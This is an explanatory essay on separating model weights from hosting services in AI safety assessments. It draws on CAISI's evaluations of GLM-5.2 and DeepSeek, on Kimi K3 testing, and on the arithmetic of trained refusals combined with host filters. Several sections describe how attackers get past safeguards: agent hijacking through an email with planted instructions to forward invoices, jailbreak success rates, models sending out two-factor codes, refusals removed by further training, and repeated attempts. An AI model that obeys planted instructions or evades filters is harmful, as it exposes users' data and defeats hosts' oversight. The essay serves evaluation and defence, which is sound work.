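# Separating the model from the service that hosts it in AI safety assessments

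## The model files and what a hosting service adds

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, is stored as a set of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. The files do nothing until someone loads the weights onto suitable hardware, and a chatbot also needs a service around them, with accounts, instructions, filters and records. The files together are the model artifact, everything around them is the serving stack, and whoever runs the weights is the host.

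Some developers keep their weights private, while others publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The same artifact may therefore run on the developer's own service, another company's servers and a personal computer. A safety test of a chatbot measures the artifact and the serving stack together, so the result may not hold on another host. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The underlying model is the same, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 routes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so testing only Fable 5 for help with cyberattacks would mostly measure Anthropic's safeguards, not what the weights can do.

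### What a download contains

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient specimen. One user's copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, has 118 files and takes up 1.56 TB. Nearly all of that is weights, in 96 pieces. The rest is small:

- a 7 kB configuration file, with the dimensions that software needs to rebuild the network
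- a 53-byte file of default settings for generating text
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces, or tokens, that the network works on
- the chat template, the rule that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model reads
- several Python programs, among them code for handling images
- a licence and a long README

The chat template is often a separate text file. Kimi K3 came without one. A user pointed out in a proposed change to Moonshot AI's repository that the prompt format existed only as Python code, which a host must agree to execute. So an artifact can include executable code as well as data.

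The number format of the weights is also part of the artifact. Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the later stages of training for these two open-weight models used 4.25 bits each for most weights, which lets the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, fit on a single 80 GB processor. Low precision is therefore part of the original models, whereas a host serving another model might have lowered the precision itself to save memory.

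### The path of one prompt

The host of a chatbot controls the app and the accounts, and decides who may sign up and whom to lock out. When someone types a question, the host's servers log the request, and the host sets how long to keep that record. Downloaded model files include neither account controls nor logging.

Next, the host's software places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. DeepSeek's is two sentences in Chinese that name the assistant and its maker and give the date. The wording is public, in a DeepSeek model card that NVIDIA reproduces, but each host has to add it to its own service. A host that uses a different system prompt, or none, runs the same weights under different instructions.

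An input filter may then check the request. For Claude Fable models, classifiers do this check. Anthropic describes them as smaller automated AI systems that detect requests in protected areas. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including web results and files. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block. The host controls these filters, and a download of the model files does not include them.

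The router, also the host's, picks the model and the machine that will answer. A flagged biology question goes from Fable to Claude Opus 5, and a flagged request for hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps this happens by default, with a notice to the user. Customers of its API, the interface through which other programs send prompts, have to configure the switch themselves; until they do, a blocked request returns a stop signal and no answer. A biology benchmark run on "Fable 5.2" through the app could thus end up partly grading Opus 5. (Some models also have a "router" inside the network, which selects groups of weights. That one does ship.)

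Hosts do not always announce such steps. Fable 5 launched with an additional safeguard against helping users build frontier AI models, which could rewrite prompts or steer the network's internal values without notifying the user. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic undid this within 48 hours of an outcry. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Beyond Release* that an interface can hide content filters, distorting people's understanding of how a model performs.

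The downloaded files come into use only at this point. The chat template joins the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new question into one string, with special markers to show who is speaking, and the tokenizer converts that string into numbers. Both ship with the weights because the model learned one particular format. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they descend from the same base model, and that using the wrong markers drastically reduces performance.

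A host may apply the format incorrectly even when it ships with the model. Some serving software could not use Kimi K3's Python code, and Unsloth, another publisher of model files on Hugging Face, posted a substitute template within hours of the release. The user who proposed the change to Moonshot's repository found that the substitute differed from the original on every conversation that declared tools. *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*, from Baseten, a company that hosts open models, attributes most quality faults to the code that handles templates, tokens and tool calls, although people often blame quantization.

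Inference software then runs the tokens through the weights, which are included in the model files. The host chooses the software and the hardware. For Kimi K3, Baseten tried its own software and two open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, using eight NVIDIA GB300 processors for each copy of the model.

The network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling uses these scores to choose one. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The model files may include a default temperature, but the host sets the value actually used. DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its own app. For the earlier Kimi K2, one of Moonshot AI's interfaces multiplied the customer's requested temperature by 0.6, so a tester who asked for 1.0 got 0.6. The chosen token is added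 to the text and the process repeats. When the model outputs a request for a tool, such as a web search, the host's software carries out the search, appends the result and runs the model again.

An output filter can still stop the answer before it reaches the screen, sometimes halfway through. The host then stores the conversation and may later search its records for signs of abuse. In September 2026 OpenAI described its protection against cyber misuse as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the surrounding system, and offline detection. The refusals are a model-level safeguard and would come with the weights if OpenAI released them. The classifiers and offline detection are system-level safeguards, which anyone who downloaded the weights would have to rebuild.

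### Three ways of running the same weights

When a developer hosts its own model, it controls both the model files and everything used to run them. It can monitor for abuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or replace the model. It also holds the users' data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's apps and APIs typically give those companies control of their data, and that the data may be physically transferred to China.

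A third-party host runs the same model files but sets up the rest of the service itself, and users' prompts go to that company. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 model on its Azure cloud and passes prompts and answers through its own content filter by default. Its catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, describes the model as "less aligned than other models". Other hosts reduce the amount of text a model can read at once. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 to read up to a million tokens at a time, but the listing in Featherless AI's *GLM-5.2* (2026) offers 32,000. A long report that fits on one endpoint (one host's network address for one named model) can therefore be too long for another.

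Closed models can also have several hosts. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, the change reached its own apps and platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a while, the same model name came with different filters depending on where the customer bought it.

Users who self-host a model take on the role of the hosting service. Solaiman and colleagues count both local hardware and rented cloud machines as self-hosting, but the difference matters for privacy because another company owns the rented machines. Self-hosting gives users control over sensitive data and a version of the model that stays the same until they change it, but it can be expensive. Solaiman and colleagues put the processors for DeepSeek V3 at $256,000 or more in early 2025. Small models need much less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs in 16 GB of memory.

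Self-hosting also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customer identity checks, API filters and deployment oversight all depend on the developer controlling the interface between users and the model. The developer loses that control when users download the model. It also cannot impose a fix, because each downstream user decides whether to adopt it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify open weights arbitrarily and spread them irreversibly.

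Developers' documentation now distinguishes the model from the service around it. Model cards began in the late 2010s as short descriptions of a single trained model, its uses and its limits. As services grew around the models, developers began to publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" because many different parties would build the systems around the model. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 when it changed how a safeguard behaved.

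### Changing one thing at a time

An assessor can find out where a risk comes from by running the same weights on a different host, then different weights on the original host, and checking each time whether the risk persists. R(*w*, *h*) is 1 if the risk appears when weights *w* run on host *h*, and 0 if it does not. The assessor starts with an observed problem, R(*w*, *h*) = 1. Changing the host gives R(*w*, *h′*), and changing the weights gives R(*w′*, *h*).

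If the risk remains when the tester changes the host but disappears when the tester changes the weights, it comes from the weights. If the opposite happens, it comes from the host. If either change alone removes the risk, it comes from the combination of the two. The risk may also remain after each change, as invented facts often do, because so many models produce them. That result doesn't identify the source, so the tester needs to compare weights or hosts that differ more.

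Comparing the same weights on two hosts separates the model from the service only if the hosts differ in the respect being tested and the weights are numerically identical. Meinhardt and colleagues note that running a Chinese model locally or on a trusted provider greatly reduces the data risk, while moving it to another Chinese cloud leaves similar concerns in place. If the new host quantizes the model or trains it further, the model has changed along with the host. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can erode a model's refusals.

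Filters cause a subtler mistake. Suppose R1 gives a dangerous answer on a bare server, and on Azure the filter catches the same answer. Someone applying the test mechanically would blame the bare server, although the weights produced the answer in both places. Stating the risk narrowly avoids this mistake. "The weights produce this answer" is a claim about the artifact and is best checked on a host that adds as little as possible, which is why CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers. "Nothing stops this answer from reaching the user" is a claim about one service. Policy can also target either the weights or a service. The governments that barred DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025 acted against a host, and the weights stayed available elsewhere.

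Outsiders usually cannot test a closed model without the software its hosting service adds, so they depend on what the developer reports. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception and inferred a similar level for Fable 5, because the underlying model is the same. That inference is fair for tendencies in the weights, but not for how often users get harmful help, because the two products are designed to differ in that respect.

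Combination risks are risks that a test of either the model or the host alone will miss. For example, a company might connect a model to its staff mailboxes, and an attacker might then send an email with an instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The host's software adds the email to the text the model reads, the model follows the planted instruction, and the software sends the invoices. The same weights could be fooled just as easily in a plain chat window, but they would have no mailbox to send from. Weights that reliably ignored planted commands would be safe even with mailbox access. To address this problem, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by source, with text from tools ranked last. Such training makes a hijack less likely, while the permissions the host grants determine how much harm a successful one can do.

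Search tools can similarly undo the filtering that developers sometimes use to keep hazardous material out of training data. Tse and colleagues regard this filtering as one of the most durable defences for open weights, but a filtered model can still use such material when a host's search tool supplies it. The researchers therefore want developers to re-test the affected parts whenever the tools or the way the model is released changes.

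The table applies the test to eleven risks, on the assumption that the substitute host or model differs in the relevant respect.

| Risk | Same weights, new host | Same host, new weights | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills learned in training | Persists | Disappears | Weights |
| Trained refusals that give way easily | Persists | Disappears | Weights |
| Political censorship learned in training | Persists | Disappears | Weights |
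| A hidden trigger planted during training | Persists | Disappears | Weights |
| Long retention of users' prompts | Disappears | Persists | Host |
| Exposure of stored data to a country's laws | Disappears | Persists | Host |
| No filter on inputs or outputs | Disappears | Persists | Host |
| Sudden withdrawal of the service | Disappears | Persists | Host |
| Planted instructions that hijack a model with access to email | Disappears | Disappears | Combination |
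| A search tool that supplies knowledge filtered out of training | Disappears | Disappears | Combination |
| A chat template that does not fit the model | Disappears | Disappears | Combination |

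## Testing the weights apart from the developer's service

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on June 16, 2026, and also offers the model through its own API. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 over the next three weeks without sending any prompts to Z.ai's API. An appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the setup in enough detail to show what each step rules out and leaves open.

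### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so any filters, hidden instructions or routing on Z.ai's service could not affect the results. It also avoided third-party hosts, because using one would have replaced Z.ai's hosting choices with another company's. Running the model on servers it controlled also kept CAISI's private test questions off Z.ai's servers.

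Downloaded files also stay the same throughout testing, but nobody outside the company can guarantee that for an API. *SLIC* (2026), a paper on training small models to design analog circuits, tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through an API in two batches of 420 tasks, run at different times with the same model name, prompts and protocol. DeepSeek solved 35.3% of one batch and 41.9% of the other, while GPT-6 Astra scored 91.0% and 90.2%. The researchers suspect that the served model or the software behind it changed, but the evidence is thin. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between batches of this size about one time in twenty, and one batch may have been harder in a way that barely affects a model that solves nine tasks in ten. With saved files, the researchers could have rerun the first batch to check whether the model had changed.

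CAISI next had to choose between the original GLM-5.2 weights, which use a 16-bit format (FP16), and a quantized version that uses an 8-bit format (FP8). It ran FP8 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. CAISI inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many different hosts, and could not confirm it by inspection. If the inference is right, CAISI's copy and Z.ai's have the same precision, so precision can't explain any differences between them. FP8 is a sensible choice for testing what users get, but an evaluator who wants to know the most the weights can do has a reason to run FP16 too.

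CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the remaining settings, including the context length, maximum answer length, temperature, system prompt and amount of reasoning. For mathematics, it also used a prompt format from Z.ai, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai therefore can't blame a poor result on settings it never intended.

CAISI then checked the whole installation by running two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. It reproduced both scores. A badly mismatched chat template, a broken tokenizer or a damaging loss of precision would probably have lowered them.

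However, the check could miss a small loss of accuracy. CAISI reports 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, so the 95% interval extends about four points either way. Both tests also consist of self-contained questions, so they would not detect a fault in the code that handles tool calls, which Baseten lists among the common causes of trouble. Such a fault would ruin a test in which the model has to operate a computer for hundreds of steps. Reproducing one published score on a task with tools would help to rule it out.

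The same check was useful when CAISI evaluated another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026. DeepSeek's own figures placed V4 Pro level with US models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score. The gap appeared on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test, and CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. The choice of benchmarks therefore explains the disagreement better than a faulty installation does.

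Tests of agents also need a scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. CAISI used scaffolds from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and limited how much text each model could read and write. For several benchmarks it counted the budget in weighted tokens:

*B* = *O* + 0.23*U* + 0.02*I*

Here *O* is the number of tokens the model writes, *U* the number of unique input tokens and *I* the total number of input tokens. An agent rereads its history at each step, so the total input grows quickly and is given a low weight. Suppose a hypothetical agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique ones, for a total input of 10 million. It uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

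Using the same scaffold and budget for every model makes their scores comparable, but the scores still depend on the scaffold and budget chosen. CAISI says that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Testing a model always requires some serving stack, so the most an evaluator can do is choose a known one and use it for every model.

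### Safeguards on and off

CAISI warns that tests run against Z.ai's API, or against other companies' copies of GLM-5.2, might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A host's filters matter most in those evaluations, because a filter can block a request for malware but won't help a model solve a physics problem.

CAISI also treated closed and open models differently, though every model kept its trained refusals. For the capability tests, it ran Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without the system-level safeguards that are enabled in their public versions. For the security and safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the closed US models, including any classifiers the developer had configured. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models ran without added filters in all the tests, as they would for a self-hosting user who added none.

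| | No system-level safeguards | Developer's service with its own safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Closed US weights | Capability tests | Security and safeguard tests |
| GLM-5.2 weights | All tests, on CAISI's servers | **Not measured** |

The unmeasured cell is GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service. The top-left cell is only partly filled, because CAISI reports what the closed US models can do without filters but not how often they refuse harmful requests without them.

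The capability comparison uses only the left-hand column, so it mostly compares weights. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. If CAISI had left the US models' filters on, they might have blocked many of the attempts. GLM-5.2 would then have looked closer to the US models, or even ahead of them, although the weights were the same.

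The safeguard comparison runs diagonally across the table, from GLM-5.2 without filters to US models with them. The weights and the stack change together. Let *C*(*w*, *h*) be the share of harmful requests that get an answer when weights *w* run on host *h*. The gap CAISI measured then has two parts:

*C*(GLM, bare) − *C*(US, filtered) = [*C*(GLM, bare) − *C*(US, bare)] + [*C*(US, bare) − *C*(US, filtered)]

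The bracket containing GLM-5.2 is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the other is what the US company's filters add. CAISI's results give the total but not the two parts, because nobody measured *C*(US, bare). The numbers below are invented to show how much this matters.

| Invented example | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, no filters: harmful requests answered | 40% | 40% |
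| US model, filters on: harmful requests answered | 5% | 5% |
| US model, filters off: harmful requests answered | 30% | 8% |
| Gap due to the weights | 10 points | 32 points |
| Gap due to the US filters | 25 points | 3 points |

An evaluator who had only the top two rows would see the same 35-point gap in both cases. In case A, a host could probably close most of it by putting a good filter around GLM-5.2. In case B, the US model refuses most requests even without a filter, so the gap comes mainly from training. Neither case gives the figure for Z.ai's own users, which would be about 40% if Z.ai ran no filter and 10% if it ran one that caught three-quarters of the harmful answers.

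CAISI's comparison is still the right one for a company choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters and subscribing to Opus 4.8, because CAISI tested each model roughly as that company would receive it. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models did. In cybersecurity, it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step.

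The comparison is much less useful to someone who wants to rate Z.ai's chatbot, or to know whether Z.ai is worse than Anthropic at training models to refuse. It also doesn't measure the most harm an attacker could do with the weights, because CAISI didn't test copies with the refusals removed. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results a lower bound, based on what an attacker can achieve through prompts alone.

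Comparisons among the open models are easier to interpret because all of them ran without filters. CAISI tested the models against attacks through planted instructions, which it calls agent hijacking. For each model and scenario, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of these hijacked GLM-5.2. In a further test with automatically generated attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. Its lead over the other open models very likely comes from the weights, but the gap between it and the US models could come from the weights, the US companies' safeguards or both.

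### The DeepSeek evaluation and Hartford's objection

The distinction between weights and service had already caused a public dispute in 2025. On September 30, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Tom's Hardware lists several of these, including mathematics contests, software repair and AgentDojo, a public framework for hijacking tests. CAISI built others itself.

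The security results drew the most attention. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528 then responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

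In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called NIST's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake because he makes open models with the refusals removed, but his main objection deserves an answer. He accepts that sending prompts to China through DeepSeek's app or API is a real problem, but says it doesn't affect people who run the weights locally or use a trusted third-party host. He argues that NIST deliberately blurred these three ways of using the model by counting local downloads while warning about national security.

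CAISI's tests kept the model separate from the service. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using vendors' APIs. This can only be true of the open models, because GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights. The hijacking and jailbreak figures therefore describe the downloaded model, which is the case Hartford considers safe. They should also hold roughly for a third-party host that adds no protection. They are least informative about DeepSeek's own app, where the company may run filters that CAISI never tested.

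The press release is much less precise. It never mentions that CAISI tested downloaded weights. It credits "DeepSeek's products" with a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models, but the figure it gives for that rise is a nearly 1,000% increase in downloads. It also quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" without separating the app from the weights. Hartford is right that a reader could easily conclude that downloading the model means sending data to China. However, the release does not accuse DeepSeek of spying or of hiding malicious code in the weights, the two accusations that a good part of his essay rebuts.

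Hartford invites readers to run the weights locally, monitor the network and see that no data leaves the machine. This is a fair test for an ordinary chat with standard software, but it doesn't test for hijacking, which can happen wherever an agent has access to email. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. Hartford himself advises testing any model for vulnerabilities and putting a separate filter around it, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the security threat "is not in the model".

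Hartford is also wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because it tested gpt-oss, which is open. In CAISI's full report, gpt-oss matched or exceeded every DeepSeek model's resistance to hijacking. The DeepSeek models, unlike gpt-oss, also helped with most of the malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak. In the same essay, Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but doesn't mention that CAISI tested it.

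Including gpt-oss also helps separate the effects of the model from those of the service. Testers can reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through their developers' systems, so safeguards in those systems might account for part of those models' lead over DeepSeek. Such safeguards can't explain the lead of a downloaded copy of gpt-oss, which comes without them. At least some of DeepSeek's weakness therefore appears to lie in its weights.

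Still, gpt-oss is a single model, and OpenAI had trained it to give text from tools the lowest authority. Hartford asks why CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and suspects that open models generally have weaker protection than closed ones. CAISI's results show that an open model can do better than DeepSeek's, but not how DeepSeek's models compare with the typical open model.

The choice of comparison also matters for capability. The press release stressed, correctly, that DeepSeek lagged behind the best US models. But in a table of scores that CAISI published in December 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Verified, where it scored 54.8% to gpt-oss's 42.6%. It lost only on the two cybersecurity benchmarks.

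One headline finding concerned the service more than the weights. The release stated that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and Hartford complained that NIST gave no method. CAISI's later evaluation of V4 Pro is clearer about the method. CAISI ran the model on its own processors but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's listed prices, such as $3.48 per million output tokens. The number of tokens a model needs for a task depends largely on the weights, but the host sets the price of each token, so someone who runs the model elsewhere will pay a different amount.

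### Kimi K3 before the weights were out

CAISI could not follow the GLM-5.2 procedure with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI launched the model on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They write that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but they don't name the host or describe the obstacle.

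As a result, Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in its own report earlier that month, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the change. The difference is small compared with Kimi K3's lead, but it is a reason not to combine figures from separate reports, even when the evaluator and benchmark are the same.

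The institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, a task they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Testing a model through someone else's service supports some conclusions better than others. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. This is evidence of weak safeguards in both the weights and the service, because the request got past the model's trained refusals and any filter the host was running. A refusal would have been ambiguous, since either the filter or the training could have caused it. A low capability score is also ambiguous, because it may reflect the weights or a host that has reduced the precision or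 limited the model's reasoning.

Like Kimi K3 before it, GLM-5.3 was available as a service first. Z.ai released it on August 14, 2026 and published its weights later, as NIST notes. When the service comes first, an evaluator can publish early results for it and repeat the tests once the weights are available.

### What other evaluators run and record

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI said it would test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had tested those two models without using their developers' own services. It does not specify whether it ran them itself or used third-party hosts, which would matter if a host had added filters.

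UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, although UK AISI placed it nearer the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. When two organisations run the same weights separately and largely agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one installation. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Otherwise, some refusals would have counted as lack of skill.

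Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* that European Union agencies have also begun to evaluate Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. Ofonagoro adds that running a model locally still requires testing, access controls and oversight.

Academic researchers and companies often use hosted copies because large models need expensive hardware. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) defines its subject as models that anyone can download, but its researchers tested at least two of the four through hosted endpoints. They reached Mistral Large 3 through an address ending in "latest", which can point to a different model after an update, but they recorded which version it pointed to at the time. They also write that DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 improved the model's later training and kept identical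 weights. These claims contradict each other because further training changes the weights.

Some evaluators choose the developer's service because they trust it more than other hosts to run the model properly. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a new model, used OpenRouter to reach several competing models and forced it to send requests to the developers' official APIs. The answers from gpt-oss through OpenRouter were so short that the model was evidently running at a lower reasoning effort than advertised, so the researchers switched to Together AI and confirmed that it used the high setting. Using official APIs suits a comparison of products at their best, but it also brings in any filters on the official service, so a safety test run this way would measure the weights and the hosting stack together.

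Readers need a record of which host the evaluators used. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025, concludes that the thing under test is a combination of provider, model, task and time. A score reported with only the model's name omits the provider, task and time.

The appendix to *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a study of how well models extract evidence from financial documents, gives a nearly full record of how the models were run. For each API response, the researchers saved the request identifier and the model name that the provider returned. For the open-weight models, which they served themselves, they list the processors, the exact version of the inference software, and a memory feature they switched off for one model because it caused a fault. Another team could rebuild the open-weight half of the experiment.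 For the API half, the returned name is only the provider's label, and it would look the same if the provider had changed the weights.

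## Refusals trained into the model and filters run by the host

When a chatbot turns down a harmful request, the user often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. The difference matters when the model moves to another host, because the weights carry the trained refusals but not the filters.

Developers teach refusal by training the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, or by rewarding the model when it declines. This changes the model's weights, the same numbers that produce all its other answers. A refusal is therefore ordinary output that training has made the likely reply to that kind of request. Developers find out which requests the model refuses by sending it many of them. After a release, anyone with the weights can change what the model refuses by training it further.

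A classifier scores how likely the request, the answer or both are to be harmful, and the host blocks anything that scores above a threshold it chooses. The host can adjust the threshold or retrain the classifier without changing the main model. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and data theft among the requests that the classifiers should always block, because help with them benefits attackers far more than defenders.

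A developer can also publish a filter, but as a separate download. In 2026, the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier. It checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers could put Shieldstral in front of it, but someone who wants to use GLM-5.2 for an attack would leave the filter out.

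### Multiplying the two layers

A harmful request gets an answer only if the model answers it and the filter misses it. Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the model answers without a filter, and *m* the share of those answered requests that the filter misses. The share that gets through the complete service is then

*C* = *a* × *m*

If the model answers 18% of harmful requests (*a* = 0.18) and the filter misses 10% of those (*m* = 0.1), 1.8% of harmful requests get through. If someone runs the weights without a filter, *m* = 1 and the figure rises to 18%. If that person also removes the refusals, *a* approaches 1 and the model answers nearly all harmful requests.

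The formula is exact only if the tester measures *m* on the requests that the model answered. A tester may instead have separately measured how often the model answers harmful requests and how often the filter misses them across the whole set. Multiplying these two rates gives the right result if the layers fail independently, but they may well fail together, because a harmful request that looks like routine security work can mislead both. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that failures are independent within each kind of request.

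| Invented example | Openly harmful | Disguised as routine work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model answers | 90 | 90 | 180 (18%) |
| Filter misses | 45 | 55 | 100 (10%) |
| Model answers and filter misses | 4.5 | 49.5 | 54 (5.4%) |

Multiplying the two overall rates again gives 1.8%, but the true figure is 5.4%, three times as high, because half of the requests that the model answers are disguised and the filter misses more than half of those. In total, the filter misses 54 of the 180 requests that the model answers, or 30%, and 18% × 30% gives the correct 5.4%.

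In general, let *A* be 1 when the model answers and 0 when it refuses, and let *M* be 1 when the filter misses and 0 when it catches the request. Then

P(*A* = 1 and *M* = 1) = P(*A* = 1) × P(*M* = 1) + Cov(*A*, *M*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *M*), is 0.036 in the example. It can also be negative. If a host trains its filter on the model's own failures, the filter may catch nearly everything the model would answer, even if it misses other requests that the model refuses. From the separate rates of 18% and 10%, a tester can tell only that the share of requests that get past both layers is between zero and 10%. To find the exact share, the tester has to send the same requests to both layers and record for each one whether the model answered and whether the filter caught it.

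Success rates per request also understate what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt had an independent 5.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.946²⁰, or about 67%. A host can notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) points out that a developer can neither screen queries nor close accounts when people run a downloaded model.

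Legitimate requests also have to get past both layers. If a model answers 95% of legitimate security questions and the filter lets 90% of those answers through, only 85.5% of the questions get an answer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the guardrails on US frontier models had blocked its requests for help. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a service answers legitimate requests, as well as how often it gives harmful answers.

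### Which layer refused in SaferAI's test

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared GLM-5.2 with closed US models on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, according to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch.

If GLM-5.2 answered every task in SaferAI's benchmark, neither its trained refusals nor any filter on the host blocked one. The model does refuse some requests; in CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious ones but none of the exploit-development tasks. SaferAI's tasks probably resemble the exploit-development tasks, which read more like professional work.

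It is harder to tell whether Opus 4.7's refusals came from its training or from a classifier, because the model has no public weights and SaferAI had to use a hosted version. The Next Web doesn't identify which one stopped the tasks. A model that refuses writes a reply, whereas a blocked request to Fable 5's API returns a stop signal with no answer. If Opus 4.7's service marks its blocks in the same way, SaferAI could use its logs to count each kind. Anthropic could also repeat the benchmark with the classifiers off. Any remaining refusals would come from the weights and would persist if the weights leaked.

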